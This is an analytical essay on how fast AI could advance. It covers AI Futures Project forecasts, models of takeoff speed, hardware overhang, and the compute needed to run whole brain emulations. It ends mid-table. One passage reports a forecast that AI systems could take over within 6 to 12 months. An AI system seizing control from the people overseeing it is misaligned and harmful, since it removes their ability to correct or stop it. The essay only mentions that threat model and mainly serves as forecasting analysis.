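The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, uses three milestones to mark the later part of AI development. The first is the Automated Coder, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines as AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second is the Superhuman AI Researcher, reached when a company would choose its AI researchers over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. The third is AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

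AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) includes a worked example of how regulation might operate. In it, outside risk assessors estimate that development would take 18 months to go from the first milestone to the last if nobody deliberately slowed it. The group describes itself as highly uncertain about takeoff speed, so the 18 months is best read as part of the example rather than as its forecast.

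Economist Li Gan built a model around the figure, which makes it easier to see what an 18-month takeoff could require. In Gan (2026), *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, capability *F* rises from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at top-expert AI, at the rate

rate of progress = φ(*F*) × (research computing)^ε

Here φ(*F*) is how productive research is when AI of capability *F* assists it. In Gan's scenario it increases tenfold over the takeoff, while the laboratory's computing doubles every six months and so grows eightfold. The exponent ε sets how much extra computing helps. If it is ½, as in one of Gan's examples, four times the computing makes research twice as fast. With that value, the equation gives these results when the other starting conditions stay the same:

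| Assumption | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Computing grows eightfold and AI makes research ten times as productive | 18 months |
| Computing grows, but AI doesn't speed up research | About 30 months |
| AI speeds up research, but computing stays fixed | About 32 months |
| Neither happens | Nearly 7 years |
| As in the first row, but with eight times the computing from the first day | Under 9 months |

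An 18-month takeoff of this kind therefore depends about equally on AI doing research and on a steady supply of new chips. An eightfold surplus of chips at the start would halve the time. Progress would also be very uneven. In the first row, the laboratory needs about 15 months to get halfway and only 3 more to finish, so for most of that time observers could mistake a fast takeoff for a slow one.

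The group's forecasts have moved a great deal within a year. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*. At that pace, the takeoff that *AI 2027* had placed within 2027 would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Before counting any help from AI, they expected it to take longer still, because they thought training compute and the number of human researchers would grow more slowly. By July their estimate of the pace had risen to about 75 percent.

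METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from this that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, an effect that large by November 2026 had less than a 4 percent chance.

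They now think the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 without a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their individual estimates of the chance of top-expert AI before 2028 range from 35 to 65 percent. Several simpler methods, such as extending the recent trend in a straight line, give dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But those methods rely on much of the same evidence, and the group has not yet worked out why its main model was wrong.

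Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, thinks the change is in the right direction but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below half. His *Quickly, There’s No Time* also reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Someone can believe that weaker systems always come first and still expect very little time between levels.

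### What the record shows about hardware and software

If Grace is right, we would expect AI developers to have spent heavily on hardware well before reaching human-level AI, and large gains to have come mostly to those who did. The heavy spending is easy to confirm. Gan cites an estimate that the computing used to train machine-learning systems has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. That pace would multiply it by about 4 million from 2012 to 2023, a period in which better algorithms brought the 22,000-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues examined.

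Since the two effects multiply, their contributions are best compared in orders of magnitude. On that measure, computing accounts for about 60 percent of the growth in effective compute and algorithms for about 40 percent. The more recent yearly rates that Genewein and colleagues use, 3.75 times for hardware and 3 times for algorithms, give a split of about 55 to 45.

But this split treats hardware and algorithms as independent. Byrnes argues from the work of Gundlach and colleagues that the most important algorithmic changes help more as models grow. If so, a developer with 2012 hardware would have gained much less from them. Some of what forecasters count as algorithmic progress would then have helped only people who were already buying more computing, as we would expect from Grace's argument.

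General-purpose AI has no clear example of a large jump on a fixed amount of computing. Yudkowsky's best candidate is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which broke the previous trend in playing strength with, in his view, little technical novelty. But DeepMind trained it on a large amount of modern hardware, so it doesn't show that a new idea can make old machines powerful. Some people say AlphaZero's ability to learn several games was also a large jump, a claim that AI Impacts had not investigated. The transformer brought a much broader advance, but developers needed years of larger training runs to get most of the benefit.

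The acceleration in 2026 is harder to fit into this pattern. If AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up at Anthropic, everything else, including faster hardware growth, caused only about a fifth. But weaker AI, still short of the Automated Coder, did the extra work, much as Christiano expected, and it ran on hardware the company had already assembled.

The best systems of late 2026 can finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Their developers built them on the largest clusters available, so Grace was right about language models: the spending came first. This doesn't show that the same would be true of a brain-like algorithm that nobody has found yet, because the companies didn't buy their chips to run one.

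A leading company also has little of its own hardware left to redirect. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory at full speed already gives half its computing to research on making AI more capable. Taking every chip away from customers and safety research would only double the computing for that research, and the company would lose its income. Other companies' data centres hold more hardware, but their owners are also using much of it for AI.

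A small hardware surplus does not guarantee a gradual takeoff either. *If Anyone Builds It* describes a scenario in which the first system needs a significant fraction of the world's computing to run. If that system is intelligent enough to find much better algorithms and chip designs, a thousand faster systems could soon follow. The system's own research would then create the surplus, and the speed of that research would limit how quickly it appeared.

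## The view that brain emulation would bring a slower takeoff

The first human-level system seems most likely to use up a large share of the available hardware if it is a whole brain emulation. Its builders copy a mind without understanding how it works, so they don't know which biological details they can leave out. To be safe, they simulate a great deal that may have nothing to do with thinking, and each copy needs far more computing power than a program designed for computers. If each copy needs enough computing power, the arrival will be hardware-limited, and the number of emulations can grow only as fast as hardware does.

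Suppose the hardware for the first emulation costs $1 billion, and emulations begin to compete with human workers when the price falls to $1 million. If the price of computing halves every two years, the fall will take about 20 years. The first emulation might also run below full speed. One that thinks at a tenth of human speed needs about a tenth of the hardware, so a project willing to accept that speed could build it nearly seven years earlier.

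An emulation also starts with only human abilities. An emulated chemist knows what the original chemist knew on the day of the scan, and nobody can make the copy more intelligent by changing a few settings, because nobody knows what they do.

### Hanson's three technologies

The economist Robin Hanson described this route in 2008, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. He guessed that the best chance of human-level machine intelligence within a century was to stop trying to understand the mind and simply copy the brain. As Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, later explained to a conference audience, this takes three technologies:

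- a scanner that records a brain in fine spatial and chemical detail
- a model of each type of brain cell, which predicts how the cell responds to incoming signals
- a large number of fast computers working in parallel

Programmers fit the scan of each cell to the model for its type, then connect the models as the cells were connected in the original brain. Hanson told John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that engineers need to know only how each type of cell processes signals, not why this produces thought.

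In 2008 Hanson expected computers and scanners to be good enough within a few decades but thought the cell models might well take longer. In a 2011 blog post, *The Singularity and economic history*, the physicist Steve Hsu wrote that emulation might take much more than 50 years even though computers would be powerful enough. Hanson replied in a comment that this seemed to put the cell models last, which "would imply a more disruptive transition".

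The order matters because it determines what is already in place when the last technology arrives. If computers come last, anyone can follow their price and estimate when an emulation will become affordable. Several groups can prepare, and each begins with very few copies. If cell models come last, the scans may already be in storage and the computers busy with other work. Once the final model is right, anyone who owns a stored scan can run it as a working mind on every suitable computer they can get. If scanning comes last, plenty of computers would also be available, but there would be few scanned brains to copy at first, so copies of a handful of people might make up most of the new workforce.

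The three technologies are also linked. In *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, Hanson points out that the easier it is to model brain cells, the easier it is to meet the other two requirements. A brain that needs little computing would probably also be easier to model. This makes it less likely that people will struggle with cell models for decades and then find that each copy needs very little computing.

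Hanson's scenario is slow only in how long superintelligence might take to arrive. In IEEE Spectrum, he argued that farming and industry had each made growth 60 to 250 times faster, and that another change of that size would make the world economy double in a week to a month. (Dividing the present doubling time of about 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months.) For this growth, it is enough that factories can produce workers quickly and that computing gets cheaper faster than the economy grows, even if emulations don't become more intelligent. Ordinary human-level emulations could therefore transform the economy within a few years, even if superintelligence were decades away.

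### Shulman's emulated engineers

Hanson and Carl Shulman argued about this on Hanson's blog in November 2008. Hanson expected the first successful project to spend its time making emulations cheaper. It would cut corners in the simulation, checking after each change that the emulated person was still sane. Gains of several orders of magnitude would come easily at first and then become hard to find. Once a copy cost less than a skilled worker's wages, somebody would start selling emulated labour. Hanson thought ideas would leak and competitors would follow closely, so the leader would rarely be much more than a year ahead.

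Shulman replied the same day, in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, that the project would do better to scan its own engineers and put the copies to work on the emulation software than to sell its emulations. As soon as an emulated engineer cost less than a human one, the project could expand its research staff by adding computers. It could also run copies at high speed to learn a new subject, then duplicate the ones that had learned it.

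He described the feedback with three quantities. The stock of knowledge *s* is the number of researcher-years already spent on improving emulations. The hardware base *h* is the amount of computing the project has, and the efficiency *e* is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

growth of *s* per year = *h* × *e*

More knowledge makes emulations more efficient, so the same hardware can run more emulated researchers, who add knowledge faster. Shulman argued that this process would be very slow with little hardware, but that ten times the hardware needed for steady growth would produce explosive growth.

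The table shows how far that holds if the project has accumulated 10,000 researcher-years of knowledge when it switches on its emulated staff. It gives the time the project would then take to double efficiency, for the first doubling and for the fifth.

| Emulated researchers at the start | Efficiency doubles when knowledge doubles | Efficiency doubles when knowledge quadruples |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 years, then still 7 years | 20 years, rising to 320 years |
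| 100,000 | 25 days, then still 25 days | 73 days, rising to about 3 years |

With a hundred times the hardware, everything happens a hundred times sooner, but returns still diminish. In the right-hand column, each doubling takes twice as long as the previous one, however many machines the project starts with. The equation also treats 100,000 researchers working for a month as equal to a smaller group working for many years, which is a generous assumption about how well research can be done in parallel.

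Shulman expected a government to supply the hardware. If it gave an emulation project a large part of the country's server farms, the project could run many millions of copies at human speed. A private firm might instead sell music, books and games made by its emulations, or make secret deals with billionaires who owned data centres. If each copy needed $1 million of hardware, server farms worth $500 billion (a figure chosen for illustration) would run half a million copies. Shulman's "many millions" would therefore require cheaper emulations.

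His argument is a serious problem for the view that emulation would bring a slower takeoff, because it doesn't depend on surplus hardware when the first emulation arrives. The first copy may cost $1 billion and do little research. The feedback begins years later, when the price of a copy falls below an engineer's wages. Owners of machines doing other work then have a reason to run emulations on them instead. Limited hardware at the start would have delayed the jump, perhaps by 20 years, but not prevented it.

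Hanson objected that being good at making emulations doesn't make a company good at making cheaper ones. A company that puts its emulated engineers to work on research gives up the rent it could have charged for them, so their labour isn't really cheap. Other companies with money can also pay for research. Shulman answered that the leader would get far more research for each dollar until others learned how to make emulations cheaply, and that it could keep the method secret for at least a few months.

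The dispute is mostly about whether one project could pull far ahead of the rest. Hanson may be right that competition would prevent this, but competition would not slow emulation research as a whole. If ten companies each hired a million emulated engineers, the software would probably improve faster than if only one did.

### Recalcitrance after the first emulation

Bostrom gave another reason to doubt that progress would stay slow. As *Superintelligence 6* summarizes his argument, recalcitrance will probably fall once the first human emulation is running. Before that, progress depends on expensive equipment for scanning brains and on the difficult work of interpreting the images. Afterwards, researchers can improve the system mainly by changing software, and they can try new ways of organizing the emulated minds. Bostrom expected diminishing returns eventually, and thought regulation, such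 as laws against experimenting on an emulated person, could slow the work considerably.

One participant in the reading group suspected a bias in this comparison. Researchers have already broken the problem of building an emulation into a long list of tasks, which makes it look difficult. Nobody has made a similar list for improving an emulation, so that work may look easier than it is.

Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky also disagreed in 2008 about how much anyone could improve a mind without understanding it. Yudkowsky doubted that engineers could make an emulation a thousand times more efficient without knowing how it worked. He argued that anyone who could do that without driving the copies insane could also make them more intelligent. Hanson answered that the first emulation would probably include far more detail than it needed, so engineers could remove a detail, check whether the emulated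 person still behaved normally, and put it back if not.

Hanson's answer seems right about unnecessary detail, and that is enough to cast doubt on the view that takeoff would be slow. Suppose a project can afford to run only one emulation, and then removes enough detail to cut the compute it needs by a factor of 1,000. The same machines can now run 1,000 copies, as many as 20 years of falling hardware prices would have allowed. Whether takeoff is slow then depends on how long it takes to remove the detail. Making the copies more intelligent is a different task, and Hanson assumed in his conference talk that early emulations would be black boxes whose parts nobody could separate or recombine.

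### Sandberg's 100,000 scenarios

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimated how often each technology needed for brain emulation would arrive last. He generated 100,000 scenarios by drawing a random value for each unknown quantity from a plausible range. In each scenario, emulation arrived when the last necessary technology was ready.

| Ingredient | How the model chooses it |
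|---|---|
| Detail required | Random, centred on a detailed simulation of the electrical activity of neurons |
| Computing budget | Between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely |
| Computing per dollar | S-shaped curves fitted to random samples of historical data |
| Scanning | Serious work begins within 30 years of 2014 and typically takes about ten more, with a standard deviation of ten |
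| Neuroscience | Begins at the same time as scanning, with a standard deviation of 30 years |

Neuroscience here means the knowledge needed to turn a scan into a working model, including Hanson's cell models. Sandberg considered it the hardest ingredient to estimate, because nobody can predict how long an open-ended scientific problem will take.

Hardware never became good enough in 20 percent of the scenarios. When emulation did arrive, half of the dates fell before 2064, and the middle half lay between 2053 and 2080. Hardware was the last ingredient in 56 percent of scenarios, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. (Rounding accounts for the missing 1 percent.)

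Sandberg calculated the "overshoot", or the number of emulations that $1 million of computing can run at human speed on the day emulation arrives. He chose that sum because an emulation costing $1 million is roughly competitive with a human worker. When hardware comes last, overshoot is always between 0.001 and 1. This range follows from the assumed budgets. For example, if a project needs its whole $1 billion to run one emulation, $1 million pays for a thousandth of one.

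When neuroscience or scanning comes last, the overshoot, meaning the number of copies that $1 million could run, can be enormous. It stays below 1,000 in the most crowded part of Sandberg's chart, which contains half of the scenarios, but he also gives a "25% percentile" of several billion and a "10% percentile" of 10¹⁶. The last figure would mean more than a million copies for every person alive.

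Sandberg never defines these percentiles. They could mean that a quarter of the scenarios exceed several billion and a tenth exceed 10¹⁶. But the figures come just after a description of a contour drawn around half of the points, so they might instead be the highest values reached by wider contours that leave out a quarter or a tenth of the points, which would mean that far fewer scenarios have such large overshoots. It is also unclear whether he was counting all scenarios or only those in which neuroscience or scanning came last. The model has a long tail that reaches into the billions and beyond, but these figures don't establish the probability of a billionfold surplus.

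The far end of the tail is also doubtful on physical grounds. Sandberg's 90 percent range for computing in 2100 reaches 3 × 10⁴⁶ million instructions per second per dollar. He also cites a limit of 10⁴⁰ operations per second for a kilogram of computer built from individual atoms. Within that limit, a dollar would have to buy about three billion tonnes of computer to reach the top of his range. If computing per dollar doubled every two years, a more ordinary pace, even a billionfold surplus would take 60 years to build up.

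Sandberg repeated the exercise with an older set of hardware data, collected by the economist William Nordhaus. Hardware then came last in only 32 percent of scenarios, neuroscience in 51 percent and scanning in 17 percent. In 51 percent of all scenarios, emulation never arrived, again because computers never became powerful enough. The two 51 percent figures match by coincidence.

These percentages must exclude scenarios in which emulation never arrives, because otherwise hardware would be the obstacle in at least 51 percent of scenarios, not 32. If the main run's percentages exclude them too, hardware either prevents emulation or delays it longest in about 65 percent of all scenarios with the first dataset and 67 percent with the second. The datasets differ mainly in how often computers become powerful enough for emulation. With the second, many scenarios that are short of hardware never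 produce an emulation, and among the scenarios that do produce one, neuroscience is more often the last requirement met. A more pessimistic forecast for computers can therefore make a hardware surplus more likely when emulation succeeds.

In a third version, Sandberg let computing grow exponentially without a ceiling, at a rate fitted to the whole historical record. That rate was slower than the recent one, so hardware was usually the last prerequisite to arrive. The median arrival date moved to 2115, and overshoots were generally small.

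Sandberg warned readers to take the predictions "with a great deal of salt" and described the inputs as his own guesses. His $1 billion limit now looks clearly too low, since companies have built AI data centres that cost many times as much. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, a project with a hundred times the budget can afford an emulation about 13 years earlier, which makes neuroscience or scanning more likely to come last. The model also draws the required level of detail independently of the time that neuroscience takes, leaving out the link that Hanson described. Adding that link would probably make the largest overshoots rarer, because they come from scenarios in which the brain turns out to be simple but researchers still take decades to model it.

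Energy might limit early emulations even after a project had bought the computers. In most of the scenarios, an emulation uses far more power than a living brain, and in some it needs more than the world's current electricity production. If the neuroscience needed for emulation comes much later, more efficient computers make power less of a problem and allow more copies to run.

Emulation therefore limits the overhang only if hardware is the last ingredient. Even then, it limits what the first project can run more than what the world can run. An overshoot of 0.01 means that one copy needs $100 million of hardware. If suitable chips worth $1 trillion (another invented figure) were already in use elsewhere, a government that seized them all could run 10,000 copies. Few people would want to do something so expensive, but the hardware would exist.

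### The warning from animal brains

Hardware-limited emulation should also give people plenty of warning. If scanners and cell models are ready but computers are too weak to emulate a human brain, researchers can emulate smaller brains first. A mouse has roughly a thousandth as many neurons as a person. If the computing required grows in proportion to the number of neurons, and the computing a project can afford doubles every two years, a working mouse emulation would come about 20 years before a human one. If affordable computing instead grows by a factor of 3.75 a year, the recent rate given by Genewein and colleagues, the gap would be about five years. People could measure how much computing the mouse emulation needed and estimate when a human emulation would become possible.

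If neuroscience is the last part of brain emulation to be solved, computers may by then be powerful enough to emulate a human brain as well as a mouse brain. Sandberg warned that a breakthrough could then come after a long period in which outsiders saw no progress and stopped paying attention. An animal emulation might still come first, because animal brains are easier to scan. Bostrom thought that even an emulated insect would make the rest of the path much clearer. But an animal emulation might give only as much warning as the time it takes to scan a person.

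The roundworm *C. elegans* gives some evidence about what is holding brain emulation back. *Past and Recent Endeavours to Simulate Caenorhabditis elegans* says that John White and colleagues had completely mapped its nervous system by 1986. Nearly four decades later, Asterisk's *We can, must, and will simulate nematode brains* still described a faithful emulation as a goal. The worm has only 302 neurons, so a shortage of computing power can't explain the delay. A wiring diagram alone doesn't tell researchers how to build an emulation that meets the essay's standard. The simulated worm should respond to a poke or a flash of light as the real one would, and its behaviour should not drift further from the real worm's over time.

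Larger brains may be different, because scanning them is also much harder. The McGovern Institute reports that many neuroscientists think mapping every circuit in a human brain and understanding its function is beyond current technology and computing power. However, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that supercomputers can already run simplified models on the scale of a mammal's brain. These models are too simplified to count as emulations, but they suggest that computers may be powerful enough for emulation before neuroscientists have the detailed knowledge it requires.

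In 2010, Sandberg advised working harder on scanning early, so that hardware would be more likely to come last. Building data centres for language models makes that less likely. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* suggests that emulation would be useful mainly if a global moratorium on AI gave the technology time to mature, and that this is unlikely. Unless such a moratorium also stopped the growth of computing, the hardware would already be available when the neuroscience was finished.

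## What it costs to run an emulated human brain

The hardware an emulation needs depends mainly on how much biological detail it has to include, and nobody knows how much is enough. A simple model could represent a brain cell by one number that rises with each incoming signal until the cell fires. A finer model could divide the cell into thousands of segments and track the voltage and chemistry in each. The finer model has far more parts. It also has to update them more often, because voltages inside a cell change faster than the average activity of a group of cells.

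### The estimates of 2008

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, estimated the cost at several levels of detail with a simple multiplication:

running compute = number of parts × operations per part × updates per second

Their main results for a human brain running at normal speed were:

| Level of detail | Parts | Operations per part | Updates per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
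| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹³ connections | 1 | 10² | 10¹⁵ |
| Individual neurons that fire in pulses, or spikes | 10¹⁵ connections | 10 | 10³ | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrophysiology: voltages and currents along each neuron's branches | 10¹⁵ segments | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²² |
| Metabolism: about 100 chemicals in each small segment | 10¹⁸ quantities | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁵ |

The last of these needs ten billion times as much computing as the first. Sandberg and Bostrom also considered simulating every molecule separately, which would take 10⁴³ FLOP/s.

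Two of the rows are less exact than they look. The entries for spiking neurons multiply to 10¹⁹, not the printed 10¹⁸. For electrophysiology, the original table lists the 1,000 operations as a rate per millisecond but seems to multiply them by 10,000 updates a second. Using the rate as listed gives 10²¹. Errors of this size didn't much trouble Sandberg and Bostrom, since a factor of ten changed their dates by only about five years.

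They calculated those dates from two trends in the processing power that a dollar buys, which grew tenfold every 6.4 years on ordinary computers and every 3.7 years on supercomputers. They gave the year in which $1 million would buy enough computing, and how many years sooner a project with $1 billion could buy it.

| Level of detail | $1 million, ordinary computers | $1 million, supercomputers | $1 billion, ordinary computers | $1 billion, supercomputers |
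|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 2023 | 2008 | 2004 | 1997 |
| Spiking neurons | 2042 | 2019 | 2023 | 2008 |
| Electrophysiology | 2068 | 2033 | 2049 | 2022 |
| Metabolism | 2087 | 2044 | 2068 | 2033 |

The supercomputer dates were wrong from the start. They imply that $1 billion could already buy 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2008, but Roadrunner, the record-breaking machine that Sandberg and Bostrom mention, reached 1.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that year.

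The dates for ordinary computers have held up well. El Capitan, an American supercomputer completed in 2024, performs 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) puts the typical cost of a modern supercomputer at $600 million. At that price, $1 billion would have bought about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2024. The slower trend predicts about half that amount, and the faster one several thousand times as much.

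At about the predicted time, a billion-dollar project could afford the computing power given by the printed figure for spiking neurons. If the correct figure is 10¹⁹, the date moves to 2029. But nobody was close to having a human brain scan to run on such a machine, or the model needed to run it.

### Two models from 2025

Zanichelli and colleagues worked out the requirements for two kinds of model in more detail. They chose these models as reference points and don't claim that either would be enough for a faithful emulation.

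The simpler one uses "leaky integrate-and-fire" neurons. Each neuron adds up its incoming signals, the total leaks away over time, and the neuron fires if the total passes a threshold. This takes as few as 4 to 40 operations per neuron per millisecond, but it leaves out what happens in the neuron's branches and some of the firing patterns of real cells.

The more complex model divides each neuron into five compartments. In each compartment, it calculates how channels in the cell membrane open and close, using equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley developed from experiments on squid. Simulating one compartment takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per millisecond. The model's synapses, the connections between neurons, also become temporarily stronger or weaker with use.

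At five compartments per neuron, the whole brain would need about 430 billion compartments. Sandberg and Bostrom give 10¹⁵ in the electrophysiology row of their table, more than 2,000 times as many. The choice of compartment count accounts for most of the difference between a machine that companies can already build and one they can't. Some researchers think two to five compartments would capture most of what a neuron does, but Zanichelli and colleagues warn that highly detailed models could need hundreds per neuron.

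Neither model can form new memories, because both leave out long-term changes in synapses. They also omit the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole brain regions, and the brain's many cells that aren't neurons.

### Why memory matters more than arithmetic

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom expected memory to be less of an obstacle than processing speed. They estimated that by 2019, $1 million would buy the 8,000 terabytes of memory needed to emulate a brain at the level of spiking neurons.

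Processors have since improved much faster than memory. Zanichelli and colleagues compare El Capitan with Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004. The newer machine performs about 42,000 times as many operations per second but has only 540 times as much memory. Its 5,400 terabytes of fast memory would not hold Sandberg and Bostrom's spiking model. (The 2008 estimate was for ordinary memory, which is much cheaper.)

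Moving data is a bottleneck too. Every two years, peak processing speed has tripled, while the speed at which chips read their memory has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the speed of connections between chips by a factor of 1.4. Over ten years, that makes processors 243 times as fast, memory about 10 times and connections about 5 times.

Moving data slows brain simulations badly. The usual method updates each neuron and synapse every 0.1 milliseconds. The computer does only a few operations on each synapse but has to fetch its data from memory every time, so the processors spend much of their time waiting. When a neuron fires, its signal may also have to reach thousands of others on different chips before the next step can begin.

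### From 200,000 chips to 20,000

A 2026 memo on emulation and AI safety estimates how many H100 chips it would take to run the more complex 2025 model. Claude, an AI model, wrote most of the appendix that contains the calculation. When the memo was posted on an online forum, one reader agreed with its conclusion but complained that it didn't explain how its author had used AI. The author replied that the ideas and most of the main text were human work.

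The calculation goes as follows:

1. The brain has 86 billion neurons. Each needs 3.45 million FLOP/s, which makes 3 × 10¹⁷ in total.
2. It has 170 trillion synapses. Updating one takes 8 operations, and doing so 10,000 times a second takes 80,000 FLOP/s. All the synapses together need 1.4 × 10¹⁹, or 98 percent of the whole.
3. An H100 performs 67 trillion suitable operations per second, so the arithmetic needs about 209,000 chips.
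4. Each synapse takes up 16 bytes. Reading them all 10,000 times a second would keep the memory of 9 million chips busy. The author assumes that careful programming could cut this to 900,000.
5. Long-term learning roughly doubles both the arithmetic and the memory.

An H100's headline speed is far higher than 67 trillion operations per second, but most of it comes from units that multiply large blocks of numbers. These units suit language models but are little use for the irregular arithmetic of brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues used the headline speed when they judged that Colossus, xAI's cluster of 100,000 H100s, could run an emulated human brain.

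Nearly all of the 10,000 updates are unnecessary, because a typical neuron in the cortex fires only one to five times a second and nothing happens at the synapse in between. Event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating in one step how it has changed since the last spike. Each update takes about 100 operations, so at one spike a second, a synapse needs about 100 FLOP/s instead of 80,000.

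The saving for the whole brain is about 44-fold, much smaller than 800-fold. Neurons' voltages keep changing between spikes, so the computer still has to update them continuously, which alone takes 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The estimated range is 10-fold to 50-fold, because chips handle scattered events inefficiently and nobody has published tests on tens of thousands of chips. Zanichelli and colleagues also expect event-driven methods to save a few orders of magnitude, but note that most simulation software doesn't support them yet.

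Storing most numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 reduces the requirement further. After these changes, an emulation needs far fewer chips for its arithmetic, but it still has to keep every synapse in memory, which takes about 3,500 terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the emulation needs about 44,000 of them.

The memo's range is 10,000 to 40,000 chips, with a central estimate of 20,000. The estimates below 40,000 assume that programmers can delete many of the weakest synapses, but nobody has shown that a detailed brain simulation still works properly afterward. The main text describes deletion as a possible further saving, but the appendix's figure of 20,000 already includes it. Without deletion, the central estimate is 40,000 chips, or about 56,000 if the data for learning have to stay at 32 bits.

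The appendix also double-counts the benefit of 16-bit numbers when calculating how many chips are needed for arithmetic. The correct figure is about 9,000, not 5,000. This doesn't affect the result, because memory still requires more chips than arithmetic does.

Simulating neurons in more detail would take much more computation. With 500 compartments in each neuron instead of five, the neurons alone would need 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Event-driven simulation couldn't reduce that, and the arithmetic would take about 230,000 chips even with 16-bit numbers.

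### How fast an emulation could run

According to the memo, an emulation could run at up to about five times human speed. With 20,000 chips, each chip simulates 4.3 million neurons and takes about 11 microseconds to update them. Each step covers 100 microseconds of brain time, so at five times human speed the chips have 20 microseconds per step, which leaves some time for communication. At ten times human speed they would have only 10 microseconds, which is less than the neuron updates alone require.

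Even five times human speed looks optimistic, because this reasoning leaves out the time needed to read the synapses. At one spike a second, by the memo's figures, the chips must move about 11,000 terabytes every second. An H100 can move 3 terabytes a second under ideal conditions, but the author expects only 10 to 30 percent of that when the data are scattered. Running at human speed would take 12,000 to 36,000 chips, and five times human speed would take 60,000 to 180,000. Deleting weak synapses would reduce these numbers too. Still, an emulation on 20,000 chips would probably run no faster than a living brain.

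Much higher speeds seem out of reach for this kind of hardware. At a thousand times human speed, each step would have to finish in a tenth of a microsecond, but a message's round trip between two chips takes about one microsecond. Somebody with surplus chips could therefore run more emulations but not much faster ones. This weakens the part of Shulman's argument in which emulated engineers learn a new subject at high speed before their employer copies them. Chips designed to imitate neurons might change this, but no one has built such a machine at the scale of a human brain.

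### The price of an hour

At a rent of $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. The memo's full range is $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported in May that rents had risen about 30 percent that year. The same increase would raise the central estimate to $52,000 an hour.

The memo's author assumes that a senior office worker costs $200 an hour. An emulation of that worker at human speed would cost 200 times as much. AI chips have become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the price of an emulation would take 20 years to fall to $200 an hour. That estimate may be too optimistic for a program limited by memory, which improves more slowly than arithmetic, but better simulation software could shorten the wait.

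Hanson's and Shulman's scenarios both depend on emulated workers becoming cheaper than human ones, but hardware that could run a single emulation already exists. On paper, El Capitan has enough memory for the full 3,500 terabytes and enough processing power to run the emulation.

### What researchers have run so far

Existing simulations show how much the memo's estimate depends on software that nobody has demonstrated. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a human-scale brain model, with 86 billion simplified neurons, that Lu and colleagues ran on 14,000 graphics processors in 2024. It took about two minutes to simulate one second of brain activity.

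Lu and colleagues would have needed about 1.7 million processors to match the speed of a living brain, if speed rose in proportion to the number of processors. The memo allots 20,000 chips to an emulation with more detailed neurons. H100s may be faster than the processors in the 2024 simulation, but most of the improvement would have to come from event-driven methods and better communication between chips.

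Intel's Hala Point, installed at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, instead uses chips that imitate neurons directly and do work only when a spike arrives. The system has 1.15 billion neurons, a little over 1 percent of the human number, but its 128 billion synapses are less than a tenth of 1 percent of the human number. It has about 110 synapses per neuron, compared with about 2,000 in a human brain. Since synapses take up nearly all the memory in an emulation, the neuron count makes Hala Point look much closer to a human brain than it is.

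Computing power is no longer a problem for simulating small brains. Zanichelli and colleagues report that one graphics processor can simulate an entire insect-sized nervous system. Researchers have whole-brain models of the fruit fly that reproduce the known behaviour of some circuits, and models of *C. elegans* that reproduce particular movements, though none is a faithful copy of an individual animal.

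Lu and colleagues didn't have a scan of every connection in a person's brain, so their model couldn't have that person's memories or skills. It does show that a large cluster can hold and update a network with as many neurons as a human brain.

### How many the world's chips could run

Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold AI chips equal to about 12 million H100s by the middle of 2025 and about 20 million by the end of that year. Chips take time to install, so perhaps 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that computing capacity rose by a factor of 2.6 in a year. A Russian news report on the finding, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives the period as the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. Multiplying 12 million by 2.6 gives about 31 million H100-equivalents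 sold by mid-2026.

If each of these had the memory and usable arithmetic of a real H100, the whole stock could run the following numbers of emulations at human speed. The smaller number in each row is the limit.

| Level of detail | Copies the arithmetic allows | Copies the memory allows |
|---|---|---|
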